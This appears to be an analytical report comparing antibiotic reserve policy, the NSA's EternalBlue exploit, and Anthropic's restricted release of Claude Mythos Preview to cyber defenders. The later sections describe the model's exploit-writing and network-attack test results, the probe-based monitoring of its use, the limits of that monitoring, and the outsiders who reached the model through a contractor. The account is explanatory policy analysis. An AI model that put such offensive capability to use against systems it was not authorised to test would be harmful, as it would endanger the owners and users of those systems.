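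*Prevalence of mcr-1 in Colonized Inpatients, China, 2011–2019* (Shen, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on timing, with a month-by-month analysis of 13,630 fecal samples from hospital inpatients. Fewer than 3 percent carried the gene before late 2013. The share then climbed to a peak in October 2016, began to fall the next month as farms started to cut back, and dropped sharply within a month of the full ban. From August 2018 it averaged 5.3 percent, still above the level of 2011 to 2013. The match between the dates makes coincidence less likely, but the drop was surprisingly fast if many farms were using up old stock, so the earlier cutbacks may have caused much of it.

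The decline was also encouraging and unexpected. Liu and colleagues had found that the plasmid survived 14 days of laboratory growth without colistin, and they expected bacteria to keep *mcr-1* even if colistin use stopped. The result from two weeks in a laboratory evidently did not hold over several years of competition among bacteria in animals' guts.

The benefits of withdrawing colistin were mostly specific to colistin resistance. *Withdrawal of Colistin Reduces Incidence of mcr-1-Harboring IncX4-Type Plasmids* compared resistance genes on the same farm before and after the withdrawal and found limited effects on resistance to unrelated antibiotics.

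Other countries that restricted colistin on farms report similar declines. Naing, Severin and colleagues (2026) collected the results in *Impact of reducing colistin use on colistin resistance in Escherichia coli*. In Spain, for example, the share of healthy pigs with *mcr-1* fell from 54 to 17 percent between 2017 and 2021. In Thailand, which banned colistin in 2017, resistance in piglets fell from 60 percent that year to 3 percent in 2019, but rebounded to 33 percent in 2020, possibly because of weak enforcement. The same study detected no resistant *E. coli* in people after 2017.

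Banning colistin on farms does not address resistance that develops in hospitals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that colistin resistance in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a frequent cause of severe hospital infections, has been rising steadily in China and in European countries. Colistin resistance at one Thai hospital rose from 14.9 percent in 2016 to 36.2 percent in 2021, according to *The First Report of mcr-1-Carrying Escherichia coli, Isolated from a Clinical Sample*. That period includes the first years of Thailand's farm ban.

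### A newer drug

Ceftazidime-avibactam is a better guide than colistin to how long a new Reserve drug lasts under modern stewardship, because colistin first came into use about four decades before it became a last resort. The European Union licensed ceftazidime-avibactam in June 2016, and by June 2018 the EU's disease control agency was warning that resistance had emerged and was likely to spread further in hospitals.

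The drug combines an older antibiotic, ceftazidime, with avibactam, which blocks some of the enzymes that bacteria use to destroy antibiotics. These include KPC and OXA-48, two common enzymes that break down carbapenems, but not metallo-beta-lactamases, a family that includes NDM. Resistance can therefore become more common if bacteria whose enzymes avibactam blocks mutate, or if bacteria with enzymes it never blocked spread as the drug kills their competitors.

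*The importance of monitoring a new antibiotic* (Guy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of resistance in English data from before the country's subscription pilot. The national reference laboratory tested 8,437 bacterial samples between 2016 and 2020 and found 968 resistant to ceftazidime-avibactam. Of these, 89 percent carried genes for metallo-beta-lactamases, so the drug would not have worked on them even when it was new. Among bacteria that had only the carbapenem-destroying enzymes avibactam can block, about 2 percent were resistant, and more than half of those came from a single outbreak. In one patient, however, resistant *Klebsiella* with an altered KPC enzyme appeared during treatment, six weeks after a test had shown that the drug would work.

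Use of the drug in English hospitals grew from 21 daily doses in the month of launch to 744 in March 2020. Over the same period, the recorded share of *Klebsiella* that was resistant fell from 14.5 percent in the drug's first full year to 6.1 percent in 2019–20. The early figures were too high because only a few laboratories tested for resistance at first, and they tended to choose suspicious cases. The English data therefore can't show whether use affected resistance early on.

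Later figures from other countries are more worrying. Salomão, Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Introduction of Ceftazidime-Avibactam in the Brazilian Market*, examined blood cultures that a private laboratory collected in nine Brazilian states. Ceftazidime-avibactam arrived in June 2018, and the share of resistant *Klebsiella* rose from 3 percent in 2019 to 9 percent in 2023. Metallo-beta-lactamases rose from 0 to 6 percent. The analysis adjusted for the course of the Covid-19 pandemic but didn't track how much of the drug each hospital used. Heavy use of carbapenems would favor the same enzymes, so the use of other antibiotics can also make a Reserve drug less effective.

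*Multicenter Point-Prevalence Study of Carbapenem-Resistant Klebsiella spp. in Türkiye* found that 12 of 20 carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* samples also resisted ceftazidime-avibactam. Twenty samples are very few, but the paper cites another Turkish study that found a resistance rate of 54.3 percent. These rates are not comparable with the Brazilian ones because the Turkish researchers tested only bacteria that already resisted carbapenems, but those bacteria cause the infections for which doctors most need the drug.

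### Resistance by AWaRe group in Kigali

If use drives resistance, bacteria should resist the drugs doctors hold back less often than the drugs they prescribe every day. Data from Rwanda's largest referral hospital allow a rough check. In *ESKAPE pathogens and their antimicrobial resistance patterns at the university teaching hospital*, Uwamariya, Dushimirimana and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,778 samples of six types of bacteria that often cause hospital infections. From 2020 to 2024, resistance averaged 79.8 percent for Access antibiotics, 51.6 percent for Watch and 24.4 percent for Reserve.

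This is the expected order. Resistance to Access drugs rose from 54.7 to 83.3 percent over the period, and resistance to Watch drugs rose from 42.5 to 57.2 percent. Resistance to Reserve drugs fell from about 35 percent in 2020 to 15 percent in 2021 and 2022, then rose to about 28 percent. The researchers see the later rise as a sign of emerging resistance, although the rate was still lower in 2024 than in 2020.

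The hospital had no data on how much of each antibiotic its patients had taken, so the study cannot link resistance to use. Companies also developed several Reserve drugs specifically to kill bacteria that resist older drugs, so some of the gap between the groups would exist even if doctors prescribed all three groups equally often.

The figures come from a referral hospital, so they don't represent Rwanda as a whole, let alone Africa. Such a hospital receives patients whom other clinics could not cure, often after several courses of antibiotics, and their bacteria are likely to be unusually resistant. The number of samples also varied widely between years, with 353 in 2022 and 1,050 in 2024. The laboratory tested fewer than a third of its *Klebsiella* samples against polymyxin B, a close relative of colistin, and found a third of those resistant. If staff tested mainly the most difficult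 cases, the true rate was lower. They also used paper disks soaked in antibiotic, a method that European and American standards bodies consider unreliable for polymyxins.

### Whether restriction reduces resistance

Hospital stewardship programs change how doctors prescribe antibiotics. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Peter Davey covered 221 studies of attempts to improve antibiotic prescribing for hospital patients. In the randomized trials, the share of patients treated according to hospital policy rose from 43 to 58 percent, and treatment became almost two days shorter. About 11 percent of patients died in both the intervention and comparison groups, which suggests that using fewer antibiotics did no serious harm. Rules requiring approval for prescriptions worked, but some studies found that they delayed treatment or damaged trust between infection specialists and other doctors.

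The effect on resistance is less certain. Few of the studies in the Cochrane review measured it, and their results varied too much to support a conclusion. In a meta-analysis of 32 studies, led by David Baur and published in The Lancet Infectious Diseases the same year, stewardship programs were associated with a 51 percent lower incidence of infection or colonization with multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria and a 37 percent lower incidence of MRSA. They had no significant effect on vancomycin-resistant enterococci.

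A halving would be a very large benefit, but these numbers probably overstate what restriction achieves. Many of the studies compared one hospital before and after a change, and hospitals often start a program when resistance is unusually high and likely to fall anyway. Some hospitals also improved hygiene at the same time. The reviews pooled programs for many kinds of antibiotics, so they are weak evidence about Reserve drugs.

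Critics of restriction object that sick patients still need treatment, so restricting one drug may shift use, and then resistance, to another. In the classic example, a hospital in Queens, New York, tried to control resistant *Klebsiella* in the 1990s by cutting its use of cephalosporins, a large family of antibiotics, by 80 percent. James Rahal and colleagues reported in JAMA in 1998 that the incidence of resistant *Klebsiella* fell by 44 percent within a year. Meanwhile, use of the carbapenem imipenem rose by 140 percent, and *Pseudomonas* resistant to imipenem became 69 percent more common.

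The same thing can happen on farms. The scoping review *Antimicrobial resistance interventions in the animal sector* describes a study of chicken hatcheries that stopped using the antibiotic ceftiofur. Resistance genes became less common at first but returned to their earlier level or higher after the hatcheries switched to another antibiotic combination.

Restricting a drug can still help when doctors substitute another. The Queens hospital had fewer of the infections it was trying to prevent, and China's ban shows that resistance can fall a long way when a country ends a use that had little to do with treating disease. But the choice of substitute matters. If doctors spare Watch antibiotics by giving Reserve drugs, they make those drugs less effective, and if they spare Reserve drugs by giving more carbapenems, they may cause more of the infections that require Reserve drugs. Preventing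 infections avoids this choice because uninfected patients need neither drug. In Baur's analysis, stewardship programs worked considerably better in hospitals that combined them with infection control, especially measures to improve hand hygiene.

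## The NSA's secret Windows exploit and its leak

A secret exploit loses most of its value when the software's maker fixes the flaw, whereas a reserve antibiotic loses its value gradually as resistance spreads. The exploit also endangers its owner as soon as someone else has it. The best-documented example is EternalBlue, a Microsoft Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret for about five years before thieves published it.

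### From secret tool to worm

EternalBlue attacked SMB, the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. Windows miscalculated the size of a list in certain incoming messages and set aside too little memory for it. An attacker could send data that overflowed into neighboring memory and made the computer run the attacker's code with the highest privileges. The victim didn't have to click on anything, so the flaw was ideal for a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself.

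The US government found the flaw sometime before 2014, according to security expert Bruce Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*. International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* quotes a former NSA official who called the intelligence gathered with it "unreal". Another feared that a target might discover the exploit and use it against the Department of Defense. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept using it.

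In August 2016, an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the NSA privately warned Microsoft when it learned that the group also had EternalBlue. Microsoft issued a patch on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14.

The first large attack, on May 12, was WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 300,000 computers, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. The US and British governments later attributed it to North Korea. On June 27, NotPetya started in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

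Wired reported estimates of $4 billion to $8 billion for the damage from WannaCry. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to the magazine that the government had assessed NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone put its losses at up to $300 million. The totals are rough, since most victims never published their costs. EternalBlue was also only one of the ways NotPetya spread.

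The NSA may have lost its monopoly on these tools well before the leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that, since March 2016, a hacking group widely linked to China had been using a variant of the NSA backdoor that EternalBlue usually installed. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt it from network traffic captured during an NSA attack, in which case the NSA exposed the tool by using it.

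### Why the patch did not protect the victims

Many organizations had not installed the patch when WannaCry struck 59 days after its release, or when NotPetya struck 105 days after. Britain's National Audit Office found that every part of the National Health Service that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, although the service's technology agency had sent warnings in March and April. A hospital can't always restart its computers when a patch arrives, and it has to check that scanners and other equipment still work afterward.

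WannaCry mainly infected computers whose owners could already have installed a free patch. The security company Kaspersky estimated that about 98 percent of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. Some computers still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer supplied free updates. The company gave everyone a patch for XP only after WannaCry had begun to spread.

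Goodin also faults the NSA for not telling the public how serious the flaw was. Microsoft rated the update critical, but it gave many other updates the same rating. If administrators had known that thieves had a working exploit, they would have had a reason to install this patch first. Other attackers would also have learned from the warning where to look. That argument for silence no longer applied once anyone could download the exploit on April 14. Four weeks later, there were still enough unpatched computers for a global epidemic.

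NotPetya could damage patched computers too. The attackers had hidden it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, so it entered many companies through software they trusted. It then used EternalBlue against unpatched machines and copied passwords from the memory of computers it had infected. With an administrator's password, it could log in to other computers on the network, whether or not they had the patch.

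After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized the US government for "stockpiling" flaws and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles, as Fortune (2017) reported. Smith had an interest in shifting attention away from Microsoft's faulty code, but his criticism is largely fair. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, the patch would have had years to spread. Some computers would still have been vulnerable. Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker, an earlier Windows worm, six years after Microsoft patched the flaw it used.

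### How US agencies decide what to disclose

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The process dates from 2010, and the Obama administration revived it in 2014. The White House first published the process's unclassified charter on November 15, 2017. The Washington Times (2017) described growing concern at the time about the government hoarding exploits and losing control of them.

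Under the charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to say whether they agree with the recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If they can't agree, a board from ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary. Its members include the CIA and the Department of Defense, but also the departments of Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should tell the software's maker within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

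In weighing the case for disclosure, the agencies look at how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do and whether users would install a patch. They balance this against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations, and whether another method would work as well. They also consider how American companies and foreign relations would suffer if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out.

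The government says that it usually chooses disclosure. Michael Rogers, then director of the NSA, put the share at 91 percent, and FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an official who said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities". The percentage is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how dangerous the undisclosed flaws are, or how long the agency used the others before reporting them. EternalBlue would count as disclosed, even though Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argues that the NSA turned to the process only once it could no longer prevent the flaw from becoming public.

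Even a board acting in good faith needs to know how likely others are to find the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, such a board would rarely vote to disclose one.

### Two estimates of rediscovery

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure this. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the research organization RAND Corporation, examined 207 exploits that a private group of researchers had built between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart thought the collection resembled what a sophisticated state might hold. They counted an exploit as "dead" when someone else publicly disclosed or patched the flaw it used.

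Many exploits were still alive when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a method from medical research that accounts for patients who are still living. They estimated that exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery (margin of error 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. The type of flaw and the software it affected did not reliably predict which exploits would last. In a typical year, outsiders found about 5.7 percent of the stock.

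Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate, 12.7 percent overall. They collected 2,679 reports of serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and counted how often a second, independent party had reported the same flaw. Among the three larger products, the rate ranged from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android.

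The studies differ mainly in whose discoveries they compare. Herr and colleagues compared discoveries by people who report flaws to the software's maker, often for a reward. These people may use the same tools on the same popular programs. Ablon and Bogart compared a private group's discoveries with the public's. The private group kept only flaws it could turn into working exploits, mostly in closed-source products such as Windows, and may have searched differently from the public. A company that runs a reward program should therefore expect more duplicates than a spy agency. Neither study measured how often two rival states find the same flaw, which is the rate that matters most to an agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret.

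Both estimates have weaknesses. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until a patch came out, because people rarely report a flaw that is already public. Their figure therefore probably misses some rediscovery. Their first version, from July 2017, also counted too many duplicates. In October they lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because Google's automated testing had produced many of the Chrome duplicates. They also removed a calculation suggesting that rediscovered NSA flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected each year.

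RAND's two main results are also hard to reconcile. If outsiders find exploits at a constant rate, as RAND assumed in its model, an average life of 6.9 years means that they find 13 or 14 percent in the first year, close to the figure from Herr and colleagues. The 5.7 percent is a median across years, and RAND seems to have calculated it from a stock that included exploits whose fate it couldn't establish, which would lower the rate. Over the whole 14 years, outsiders found about 40 percent. Some of the gap between the two studies may therefore come from how the rates were calculated.

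### Rediscovery with AI

Both studies describe a period when finding a serious flaw took scarce human skill. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, have seen this change. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), longtime kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By spring 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, and most were correct. Every day, the list was also getting duplicate reports of a flaw from different people using AI tools, which had never happened before.

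Duplicate reports also arrive quickly. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, described separate groups reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed in May that developers treat any flaw found with ordinary AI tools as already public. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, agreed almost entirely but wanted an exception for people who had done unusual work to guide the model, and added that luck counted even more than skill. Under the kernel's updated instructions, people report AI-found flaws directly to the responsible developers instead of the private security list, according to Tom's Hardware.

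These accounts don't give a rate comparable to the 2017 figures. *HoF-Bench* (2026) comes closer by testing whether ten models below the frontier could rediscover 95 published flaws that AI had found. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all the models together found 84. Real searchers would do worse because they don't know in advance which code contains a flaw. Repeated attempts by the same model often gave different results, which supports Tarreau's remark about luck.

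Flaws that models find less consistently may stay secret longer. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Of the flaws they found that a conventional scanner had also found, 85 percent appeared in all five runs. Only 14 percent of their other findings appeared in every run, and about half appeared just once. Some of these other findings were probably false alarms, so the contrast for real flaws may be smaller.

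Keeping source code closed no longer does much to hide flaws. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had seven models search compiled Windows code, the kind of code that contained EternalBlue's flaw. The best model found 116 distinct bugs, the next best found 56, and three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. A government that keeps a Windows flaw today cannot count on it staying secret for 6.9 years, the average RAND found. The gap between the models also suggests that the strongest one finds flaws that the others will miss for a while, perhaps only until the next release.

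In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, Rob Joyce (2026) similarly called every code repository people rely on "a liability with a clock on it". Joyce had released the 2017 charter as White House cybersecurity coordinator. Faster rediscovery strengthens the case for disclosure in the equities process, but it could also tempt an agency to use its exploits sooner, before they stop working.

However, RAND noted in 2017 that if software contains a great many flaws, fixing one protects users only a little, because an attacker can find another. The 116 bugs in the Windows test suggest that Windows still has a great many flaws. If so, defenders would have to fix many of them to make an attacker's search noticeably harder. Pesoli (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI is making candidate flaws easier to find, while maintainers' time to review reports and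 release fixes is becoming scarce.

### What carries over to a reserve model

The NSA's exploit was useful only while Windows users remained vulnerable. A company that holds back a model for defense wants flaws fixed, because finding one protects nobody until then. The main complaint against the NSA was that it left the public exposed for the sake of its own operations. That complaint doesn't apply to such a company, though it would apply to a government that used the same model to collect flaws for spying.

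Both a secret exploit and a withheld AI model can be stolen. The thieves who took EternalBlue got a small program that almost anyone could run. A large AI model's parameters are harder to copy unnoticed and require expensive hardware to run, but a thief may not need them. Someone with a stolen account can use the model until the company notices. Anthropic has already had to deal with unauthorized access to Mythos Preview.

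A thief could also take the list of vulnerabilities the model has found. In early November Anthropic still knew of no patch for most of those it had reported to open-source projects, so a complete copy of the reports would probably give an attacker a large collection of unfixed flaws. Anthropic will have this unintended stockpile for as long as its model finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

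The NSA knew which flaw EternalBlue used, so it could tell Microsoft what to fix, and everyone who installed the patch was safe from that exploit. Recovering from the theft of a model would be harder in this respect, because the company could warn its partners of the flaws it already knew about, but not of the new ones the thief would find.

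## Project Glasswing: Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public. It also announced Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws.

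Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Other developers want the same improvements, so their models will probably gain similar hacking skill.

Anthropic worried most that the model could combine several flaws into a complete attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call this ability one of the main reasons for restricting it. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, and writing an exploit has taken experts a lot of time. A model that writes one in hours could enable many more governments and criminal groups to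 carry out such attacks.

### The terms

Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself. The other eleven were three large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access to the model and could use it to scan their own code and open-source projects.

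The partners were to use the model only for defense. Anthropic expected them to search their code for vulnerabilities, test compiled programs without looking at the source, secure the devices on their networks and carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on their own systems. Several of these tasks require the model to do what an attacker would do, so whether a use counts as defense depends on whose systems the partner tests.

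Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security. The Linux Foundation received $2.5 million of this for the security initiatives Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million.

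"We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available," Anthropic wrote, but it still meant to release other models of that class once its safeguards were good enough. Glasswing therefore gave defenders a head start, with tiered access to follow.

### Evidence for the model's abilities

Outsiders could check little of this at launch. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could not safely describe the rest. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let readers confirm later that the company had those reports in April.

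One of the flaws it could describe was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to open video files. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. This resembles the imaginary video library in the first section, except that the real flaw was less dangerous. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

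Anthropic's comparison with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, is more informative about exploits. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. In the model's system card, a report on its testing, Anthropic adds that the test left out some of Firefox's defenses and that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models after the testers removed those two flaws.

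By May 22, outside security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the vulnerabilities that the model had found in open-source software and rated high or critical, according to the program's first progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They confirmed 90.6 percent as real, but only 62.4 percent as both real and high or critical in severity. So nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. At launch, Anthropic had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases, a figure that now looks too favorable.

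The best independent evidence from the launch period comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

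The second kind tests whether a model can carry out a long attack. The institute built a simulated company network in which the attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete another simulation, of an industrial control system, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part.

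These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders and few defensive tools, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The model also improved during the preview. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. A developer that tests a restricted model once and then keeps updating it can therefore underestimate the capabilities it has given its partners.

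Both sets of tests measure how well the model can attack systems, so they are more direct evidence for Anthropic's reasons for withholding it than for its usefulness to defenders, which depends on how many flaws people fix.

### How access works

Anthropic controls misuse in two ways, by choosing who can use the model and by monitoring what they do with it. The monitoring relies on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works. They look for three kinds of use:

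- Prohibited use, which is almost never innocent, such as developing a computer worm.
- High-risk dual use, which has some legitimate purposes but could cause serious harm, such as writing exploits.
- Dual use, which is usually legitimate, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

For Glasswing participants, Anthropic blocked none of these uses. It reasoned that defenders need to do such things and that only a few trusted organizations had access. In models for the general public, it planned to block prohibited use and most high-risk dual use. The Glasswing exemption covered only cybersecurity, and Mythos Preview still had filters against help with chemical and biological weapons.

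A probe that doesn't block anything can only alert Anthropic to misuse, perhaps after the damage is done. If a partner's employee had asked the model for an attack on someone else's network, only the model's own refusals, which are not fully reliable, could have prevented it. The design therefore relies mostly on vetting.

A company such as Microsoft can scan its own products with the model and send the findings straight to the programmers who fix them. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, so Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. After the model reports a flaw, a second copy checks whether the flaw is real and worth attention. Anthropic or one of six outside firms then reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report for the maintainers.

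This checking is slow, but it spares maintainers from false alarms when many already receive large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. Some maintainers preferred to get the findings unchecked, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked findings by May 22. Others asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Giving more defenders access to the model does not help these maintainers unless someone also helps write the fixes.

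Confidentiality terms initially limited what participants could share. Anthropic says the partners had requested these terms because they feared that attackers would target them. In May, the company loosened the terms, according to the Reuters article *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). Partners could then share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, as long as they followed the usual responsible disclosure rules. Without this change, two companies with the same flaw in their products might have had to discover it separately, and a company outside the program might not have heard of it.

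### From 50 organizations to 200

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the first 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in industries the first group had hardly covered, including power, water, health care, communications and hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

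Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model, but the company did not describe them in the announcement. It chose organizations whose code could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This choice favors suppliers whose fixes reach many customers. It leaves out individual hospitals and town water companies, which have to wait for their suppliers to send patches and then install them.

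Demand far exceeded the number of places. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The US government reportedly resisted an earlier plan to add 70 organizations. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Two hundred is a small fraction of that, and vetting applicants individually would be too slow to reach the rest in time, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months.

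The head start was shorter than that. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that on May 28 the company said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would release models with comparable abilities within weeks. In its June 2 announcement, Anthropic still said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built sufficiently robust safeguards. One week later, nine weeks after Glasswing launched, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that diverts some high-risk cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Participants kept an advantage because they could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. In October Anthropic moved them into a broader program with three levels of access for security professionals.

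### Two leaks

The first leak came before the launch and exposed information about the model, but not the model itself. Fortune's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. One was a draft announcement that called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and outlined a plan to give defenders a head start. The company's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed public access to the files after Fortune alerted it.

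This warned competitors and attackers what was coming but gave them nothing they could use to hack anyone. It also lowered the share prices of security companies. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several others fell by 5 to 11 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*.

The second leak let outsiders use the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents it had seen. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access,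 and the group then guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data.

Anthropic said that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. When Jungco reported on the investigation in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, it was still open and the full extent of the access was unclear. In its statement, Anthropic did not confirm the intrusion outright, but it disputed none of the details, and Bloomberg's documents make the report credible.

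The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity, which limited the harm and may also explain why its access lasted two weeks. Anthropic's probes detect hacking rather than unauthorized users, so they were unlikely to flag an intruder who used the model for something else. Checking the security of Glasswing's members would not have helped either, because the intruders came in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

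David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must have broken in already. There is no public evidence for that, though a state that had broken in would be unlikely to announce it. His argument about leaks is stronger, and it applied even more after June, when the number of participating organizations quadrupled.

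### Was it marketing?

In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Anthropic had in fact offered $100 million in credits, so at first it was subsidizing defenders. Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor and had adopted a similar policy. By June it was vetting security researchers and giving them a version of its GPT-5.5 model with fewer restrictions.

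Still, the restriction had commercial benefits. It brought Anthropic a great deal of attention and got some of the world's largest companies using a model they would later pay for. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because recipients spend them on Anthropic's own service. Axios notes that selective access lets both companies earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals. Anthropic also had a practical reason to wait, since in the draft that leaked in March it described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release.

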